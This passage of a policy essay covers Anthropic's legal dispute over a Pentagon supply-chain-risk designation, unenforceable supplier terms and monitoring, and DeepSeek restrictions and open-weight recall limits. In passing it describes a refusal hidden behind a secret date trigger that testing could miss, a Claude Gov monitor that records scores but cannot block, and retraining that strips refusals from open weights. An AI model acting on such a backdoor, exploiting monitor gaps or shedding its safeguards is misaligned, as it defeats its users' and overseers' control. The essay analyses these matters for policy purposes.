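Anthropic had to challenge the other designation in a different court, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. The D.C. Circuit's decision, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), concerned a 2018 law with a broader definition that covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it to disrupt its use or deny it to the government.

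Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic's training could fit this definition. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and these had more than once stopped the model from performing tasks for government users. The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic shapes every new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using systems "trapped in amber". The ruling therefore rests on Anthropic's power to train the next model rather than any power to interfere with the current one.

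The majority also rejected the free-speech claim. In its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. It held that the need to act quickly justified hearing Anthropic's objections after the exclusion. The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the two courts disagree more about why the Pentagon acted than about how to define a supply-chain risk.

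Judge Karen Henderson dissented, taking "manipulate" to mean deliberate subversion or deception because it appears in a list with "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function". On the majority's reading, whichever company replaces Anthropic must accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's statements point to other kinds of threat.

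### Where the cases stand

Anthropic won in California but remains excluded under the 2018 law. Michael said on 3 September that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* (2026). The appeals court had refused in April to suspend that designation while it considered the case.

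On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the California ruling.

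Congress may settle part of the question first. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reported over the summer that a defence bill for next year would prohibit designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

### Is a supplier's influence a security risk?

The Pentagon's argument, as the appeals court's majority largely accepted it, depends on five premises:

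1. A model's behaviour depends on how its maker trains it.
2. Anthropic trains its models to refuse some tasks and objects to some military uses.
3. The Pentagon needs new versions, because old models soon fall behind.
4. Testing cannot reveal everything that a new version will refuse to do.
5. A refusal during an operation could cost lives.

If all five are true, Anthropic could deny the military something it needs, even by accident.

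The fourth premise is stronger than Lin's ruling suggests, because tests easily miss rare failures. Testers can catch more of them by concentrating on surveillance and weapons, the areas where Anthropic has objections. But if someone had deliberately tied the refusal to a secret trigger, such as a date, even a very large test could miss it.

However, this is true of every supplier. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model, so replacing Anthropic would not remove the problem. Only the second premise distinguishes Anthropic from other suppliers, and it is weak evidence of a plan to interfere, because a company that intended sabotage would have had good reason to sign the "all lawful uses" clause and say nothing.

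The argument supports testing updates carefully and may justify choosing a supplier with fewer objections, but it is a much less convincing reason to exclude Anthropic from other companies' military contracts. Anthropic's lawyer told the appeals court that the government could simply not buy a model that didn't meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). The majority thought it reasonable for the government to cut ties completely instead of examining how each contractor used Claude.

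### Terms that the supplier cannot enforce

Anthropic cannot access the deployed model, which addresses the fear of a kill switch but also means the company cannot check whether the military respects its two prohibitions. A monitor in Claude Gov, the military version of Claude, records a risk score for each request, but it cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

To enforce its terms, Anthropic would first have to hear about a violation from a contractor, an employee or a journalist. It could then sue, or decline to supply the next model. Either could take months, and neither would undo surveillance that had already happened.

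Even asking about a possible violation proved risky for Anthropic. After US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, an Anthropic executive reportedly raised concerns with the contractor Palantir about Claude's role. Amodei later assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection, but Michael still cited the questions in his memo as a sign of hostility. Anthropic had few other ways to find out how the military was using its model.

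Unenforced terms still have some value, because officials usually prefer not to break a contract. The Pentagon is unlikely to have fought so hard to remove terms it expected to ignore. But such terms probably work least well in secret programmes, where few people know enough to object.

Anthropic could instead train Claude to refuse the prohibited tasks, which would work even on a sealed network. But a model often cannot tell whether a task is prohibited. A request to analyse 500 phone records may look the same whether a court has approved the search or an official is spying on protesters. Refusing such requests would obstruct lawful investigations, but accepting them could help with mass surveillance split into thousands of ordinary requests.

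Acting attorney general Todd Blanche also made an argument from democracy. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, he said that operational control belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". This is a good objection to giving a supplier a veto during combat. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could phone it for an exception to its terms, which would slow decisions in an emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions. A supplier that declines in advance to sell its product for a particular use leaves the military in command, provided the military can buy from another company.

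### Directive 3000.09 and the operator's stop

The Pentagon's own rule on controlling autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Trained operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the military must be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A weapon that cannot stay within the time and area its operators intended must end the attack or request further instructions.

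The directive allows autonomous weapons that choose their own targets, but senior officials must approve certain types before development and again before use. Anthropic's prohibition on lethal autonomous warfare was therefore stricter than the Pentagon's policy.

The Pentagon last overhauled the directive in January 2023. It can change the directive without asking Congress, and may have altered the 2023 text by December 2026. A supplier therefore has reason to want its own limits in the contract, since a promise to follow department policy offers little protection if the department can rewrite that policy.

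Operator control and supplier control guard against different dangers. Suppose a ship's automated defences misidentify a fishing boat as an attacker. An officer on board can see the error and turn the system off, while an engineer at the company that built the model may not even know where the ship is. But if a government uses a model to track its critics, the operator can turn the system off but has no intention of doing so, because the system is doing what the operator wants.

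### Customer consent and an independent stop

One compromise would let a supplier change a military model only with the customer's consent. The Pentagon already has most of this control, because it decides when to install a new version. A contract could add a list of the tasks each version is trained to refuse, and a guarantee that the old version will stay available until the new one passes its tests. This resembles the change control plans the FDA approves for medical devices. It would reduce the risk that an update surprises the Pentagon, but would not help Anthropic detect violations of its terms.

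The power to stop the model could also go to someone independent of both sides, such as a court or a panel of inspectors with security clearance. This is a bad idea for weapons in combat, because an outsider would usually know less than the commander.

Inspection makes more sense for surveillance, which tends to run for weeks or months. Inspectors could read the logs, compare them with the legal authority for each search, and suspend a programme while a court reviewed it. They would need protection from dismissal by the officials they inspect, and the power to see classified records without the department's permission. Both would probably require an act of Congress. A more modest version could start without new legislation if the Pentagon let cleared auditors examine the risk scores that Claude Gov already records.

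## DeepSeek: restricting a service whose model is public

Anthropic cannot access the copies of Claude inside the Pentagon's systems, but it still decides who gets a copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded in 2023, gave up that control over its R1 model in January 2025 by publishing the model's trained parameters (the weights). Anyone with suitable hardware can copy and run an open-weight model like R1. DeepSeek also offered R1 through its own chatbot, which reached the top of Apple's US app store within days.

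Regulators in Italy and South Korea restricted the chatbot within weeks. Both acted under data protection law because of how the company handled users' data, not what the model could do.

### Italy: an order within two days

On 28 January 2025 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked the two companies behind DeepSeek what personal data they collected, on what legal basis, and whether they stored it in China. The Garante (2025) gave them 20 days to answer. They replied the next day that they had not entered the Italian market, had removed their app from the Italian app stores, and were not subject to EU data protection law.

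When the Garante checked on 30 January, the app was gone, but the website still worked for anyone who had already registered. The Garante concluded that the companies were serving people in Italy and issued an order the same day.

The order, published as the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), rests on Article 58(2)(f) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets an authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. The Garante found that the privacy policy was only in English and did not give a legal basis for each use of data. It also objected to the storage of data in China, the lack of a representative in the EU and the companies' failure to cooperate. The companies had to stop processing the data of people in Italy as soon as they received the order. If they defied it, they could face criminal penalties and a fine of up to €20 million or 4%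 of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A chatbot cannot answer without processing what people type, so the order amounted to a ban on the service. But it bound only the two companies, which were in China and denied being subject to it. It did not require internet providers to block the website, so its success depended on the companies' compliance.

The ban was still in force a year later, according to the January 2026 study *DeepSeek One Year Later*, and the Garante does not appear to have lifted it since. DeepSeek rewrote its privacy policy for European users in February 2025. It appointed an EU representative on 28 May, a week after the Greek data protection authority ordered it to and four months after the Italian order. The narrow Greek demand probably worked faster because the company could meet it in a few days and anyone could check whether it had.

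Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, has meanwhile treated DeepSeek much like any other supplier. In June 2025 it opened a case over the company's alleged failure to warn users that answers could be false. Reuters' *Italy closes probe into DeepSeek after commitments to warn of AI 'hallucination'* (2026) reported in January that the authority had closed the case in return for binding commitments. These include permanent warnings in Italian below the chat window, according to the AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on "hallucination" risks* (2026). The warnings are useful mainly if people in Italy use the chatbot, but the Garante's order bars the company from processing those people's data.

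### South Korea: a suspension by agreement

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission wrote to DeepSeek on 31 January 2025, 16 days after the service launched there. It soon found that DeepSeek was sending users' data to other companies, including ByteDance, TikTok's owner, without proper consent. The commission recommended that DeepSeek suspend the app while it fixed the problems, and DeepSeek agreed, according to Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*. From 6 p.m. on 15 February, nobody could download the app from Apple's or Google's Korean stores.

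The Edge Malaysia (2025) reported that people who already had the app could keep using it and that the website stayed open. The commission advised these users not to enter personal information. DeepSeek blocked the transfer of users' prompts to Volcano, a ByteDance subsidiary, only on 10 April, so existing users' prompts could still have reached Volcano for 54 days after the suspension began.

During the suspension, DeepSeek let users keep their prompts out of training, wrote a Korean privacy policy, introduced age checks and fixed security weaknesses. On 24 April the commission published its findings and recommended that DeepSeek establish a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already sent to Volcano, and find and delete any data from children under 14. If DeepSeek accepted the recommendations within ten days, they would have the same force as an official correction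 order, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

DeepSeek restored the app on 28 April, after 72 days. *DeepSeek resumes services in South Korea after privacy compliance* (Lee, 2025) reported that the company had formally accepted the recommendations. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* called the acceptance partial and quoted an official who said the commission had not yet verified that the prompts at Volcano were gone, which was one of the main conditions. DeepSeek had 60 days to report on its compliance, and the commission planned to inspect it at least twice a year. The latest recorded step is a finding of 27 November 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists it as covering the suspension and the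 corrections.

South Korea won more changes than Italy did, but it left existing users exposed for weeks. *DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the company's better cooperation in South Korea partly to the reputation of the country's commission, which had ordered AI models destroyed in an earlier case. DeepSeek also wanted to stay in Korea. The commission's chair, Ko Hak-soo, said the company considered the market important, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). DeepSeek had much less to lose from a ban in Italy, where it said it had no plans to enter the market.

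### Four ways to use the same model

Both countries restricted DeepSeek's service, which is only one of the ways to use its model.

| Way of using the model | Who can stop it | Italy's order | South Korea's suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's app and website | DeepSeek (Apple and Google can stop app downloads) | Covered | Covered new app downloads only |
| DeepSeek's paid programming interface | DeepSeek | Probably covered for the data of people in Italy | Not covered |
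| Copies hosted by other firms | The hosting firm | Not covered | Not covered |
| Copies on private machines | Whoever controls the machine | Not covered | Not covered |

DeepSeek's programming interface lets other companies' software send requests to its servers for a fee. The Garante defined the service as the app, the website, and "software and related services", which seems broad enough to include the interface.

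Suppose an Italian travel agency builds its booking assistant on R1. If it uses DeepSeek's interface, customers' messages go to DeepSeek, and the order probably applies. The agency could switch to a copy of R1 hosted by a cloud company in Frankfurt, or install one on its own server. DeepSeek would then receive no messages, so the order would have nothing to prohibit, although customers would still be using the same model.

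For data protection, this gap is mostly harmless. Moving the model off DeepSeek's servers also keeps users' messages away from DeepSeek, and the Garante can enforce the travel agency's own duties under the GDPR. India's technology minister suggested hosting DeepSeek's model on Indian servers after security checks. The gap would be serious if the model itself were dangerous. If R1 could help someone build a weapon, every copy could do the same, wherever it ran.

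### Why nobody can recall published weights

A copy of a model's published weights works without any connection to the developer. Waymo could reach every car and Anthropic ran every copy of Fable 5, but DeepSeek can shut down only its own service, not the copies of R1 that others hold.

Suppose a developer learns that its open-weight model is dangerous after 10,000 people have downloaded it. The developer can delete the files from its own page, but any of those people can upload them elsewhere. It can also publish a corrected version, which perhaps 9,000 of them will install. The other 1,000 will keep the old one, and they are likely to include anybody who wanted the model for its dangerous ability. Replacing 90% of the copies might therefore remove hardly any of the danger, whereas a carmaker that repairs 90% of its faulty cars removes most of it, because owners have no reason to want faulty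 brakes.

Built-in safeguards don't solve the problem, because a model learns to refuse harmful requests through training, and anyone with a copy can change the parameters those refusals depend on. Ansari concludes that further training can remove these internal controls, while controls that a platform applies from outside can persist. For example, Fable 5's classifiers were separate systems on Anthropic's servers, so customers could try to get past them but not delete them.

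The EU AI Act defines a recall to include disabling a system's use, but an authority cannot disable copies that it cannot find.

### What regulators can still enforce

Once a model's weights are published, no single company can prevent all later misuse, so requirements that apply before release matter more for open weights than for a hosted service. A regulator could require developers to test a model with its safeguards removed, since some users will remove them. It could also require developers to offer the most capable models only as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights, so that they can withdraw a model if customers discover a danger.

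The EU's threshold of 10^25 training operations could miss some models that such duties should cover. In Ansari's example, an ability takes 10^26 operations to train into a model that answers in one pass, but might take only 10^24, a tenth of the EU threshold, in a model that reasons for longer or makes repeated attempts. A developer can also stay below the threshold by adapting somebody else's model, which open weights make easier.

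Once a model is public, copies on rented servers are the easiest to control, because a hosting company can identify its customers and cut them off. Ansari discusses proposals to make cloud companies check customers' identities and keep records, much as banks do to prevent money laundering. These proposals were mainly aimed at customers who rent a lot of computing power for long periods to train a model. People who use a finished model send many small, automated requests, which are harder to check, and monitoring each one would intrude on their privacy.

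Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face could stop distributing a dangerous model and warn people who had downloaded it. If no rule requires this, a regulator may have to rely on persuasion, which failed with the app stores in Germany. In May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek to withdraw its app or comply with the GDPR. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner used the EU's Digital Services Act in June to report the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The reports were not binding, and both companies kept the app in their German stores.

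They may have had good legal reasons to do so. The commissioner relied on the GDPR's rules on transferring data out of the EU. *DeepSeek One Year Later* points out that, under EU guidelines, those rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from users, although other parts of the GDPR do. A store or model-sharing site is badly placed to settle that question. A better rule would let a regulator or court decide whether a model is unlawful and, if it is, give the site a fixed deadline to remove it. Sites in other countries might still offer copies, but ordinary users would be less likely to come across one.

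Regulators can also restrict the organisations that use a model, without help from its developer. In February 2025 Australia told government bodies to find and remove all DeepSeek products from their systems. The United States ordered civilian federal agencies to remove DeepSeek in October 2026, according to Blasting News' *USA blocca DeepSeek AI per sicurezza nazionale* (2026). Blocking a website does not affect a copy already on a laptop, so such orders need to mention downloaded models explicitly. In August 2025 the University of Idaho explicitly included open-weight models when it banned DeepSeek's products on equipment owned by the US Department of Energy. Employers that fear an audit will follow these rules, but they will not stop a criminal from using a private copy.

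Limits on large-scale computing could affect even criminals. About 700 agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face. If one workstation could run four agents, an attacker who wanted that many would need 175 workstations, or would have to rent processors from a company that might notice. But Ansari warns that developers can now fit abilities that once required a data centre into models small enough for consumer hardware. If a workstation could run 70 agents, the attacker would need only ten workstations.

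### The case for publishing weights

Published model weights can't be recalled, which makes restrictions hard to enforce but also protects legitimate users. Every customer lost Fable 5 on the evening of the US order, but a company that runs R1 on its own servers would keep the model if DeepSeek went bankrupt or a foreign government ordered it to stop serving customers. Hugging Face also had to use an open-weight model to analyse the July attack on its servers.

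Outsiders can also test an open-weight model as often as they like and publish the results without the developer's permission. Reading the parameters does not reveal everything a model might do, but anyone who finds a fault can try to correct it. A hospital could retrain an open-weight sepsis model for its own patients and keep using the old version until the new one passed its tests, whereas it would have to wait for the supplier to change a closed model.

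The risk of publishing a model depends on what people can already get elsewhere. DeepSeek presented R1 as a match for a model that OpenAI had already released, so publishing it probably gave criminals little new. The best open-weight models still trail the strongest closed ones by some months, and defenders can use that time. Suppose a closed model can find a new kind of software weakness, and an open-weight model can do the same six months later. If defenders get early access to the closed model and need four months to repair their systems, they finish in time. If they need ten, attackers have four months to use the open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw it.
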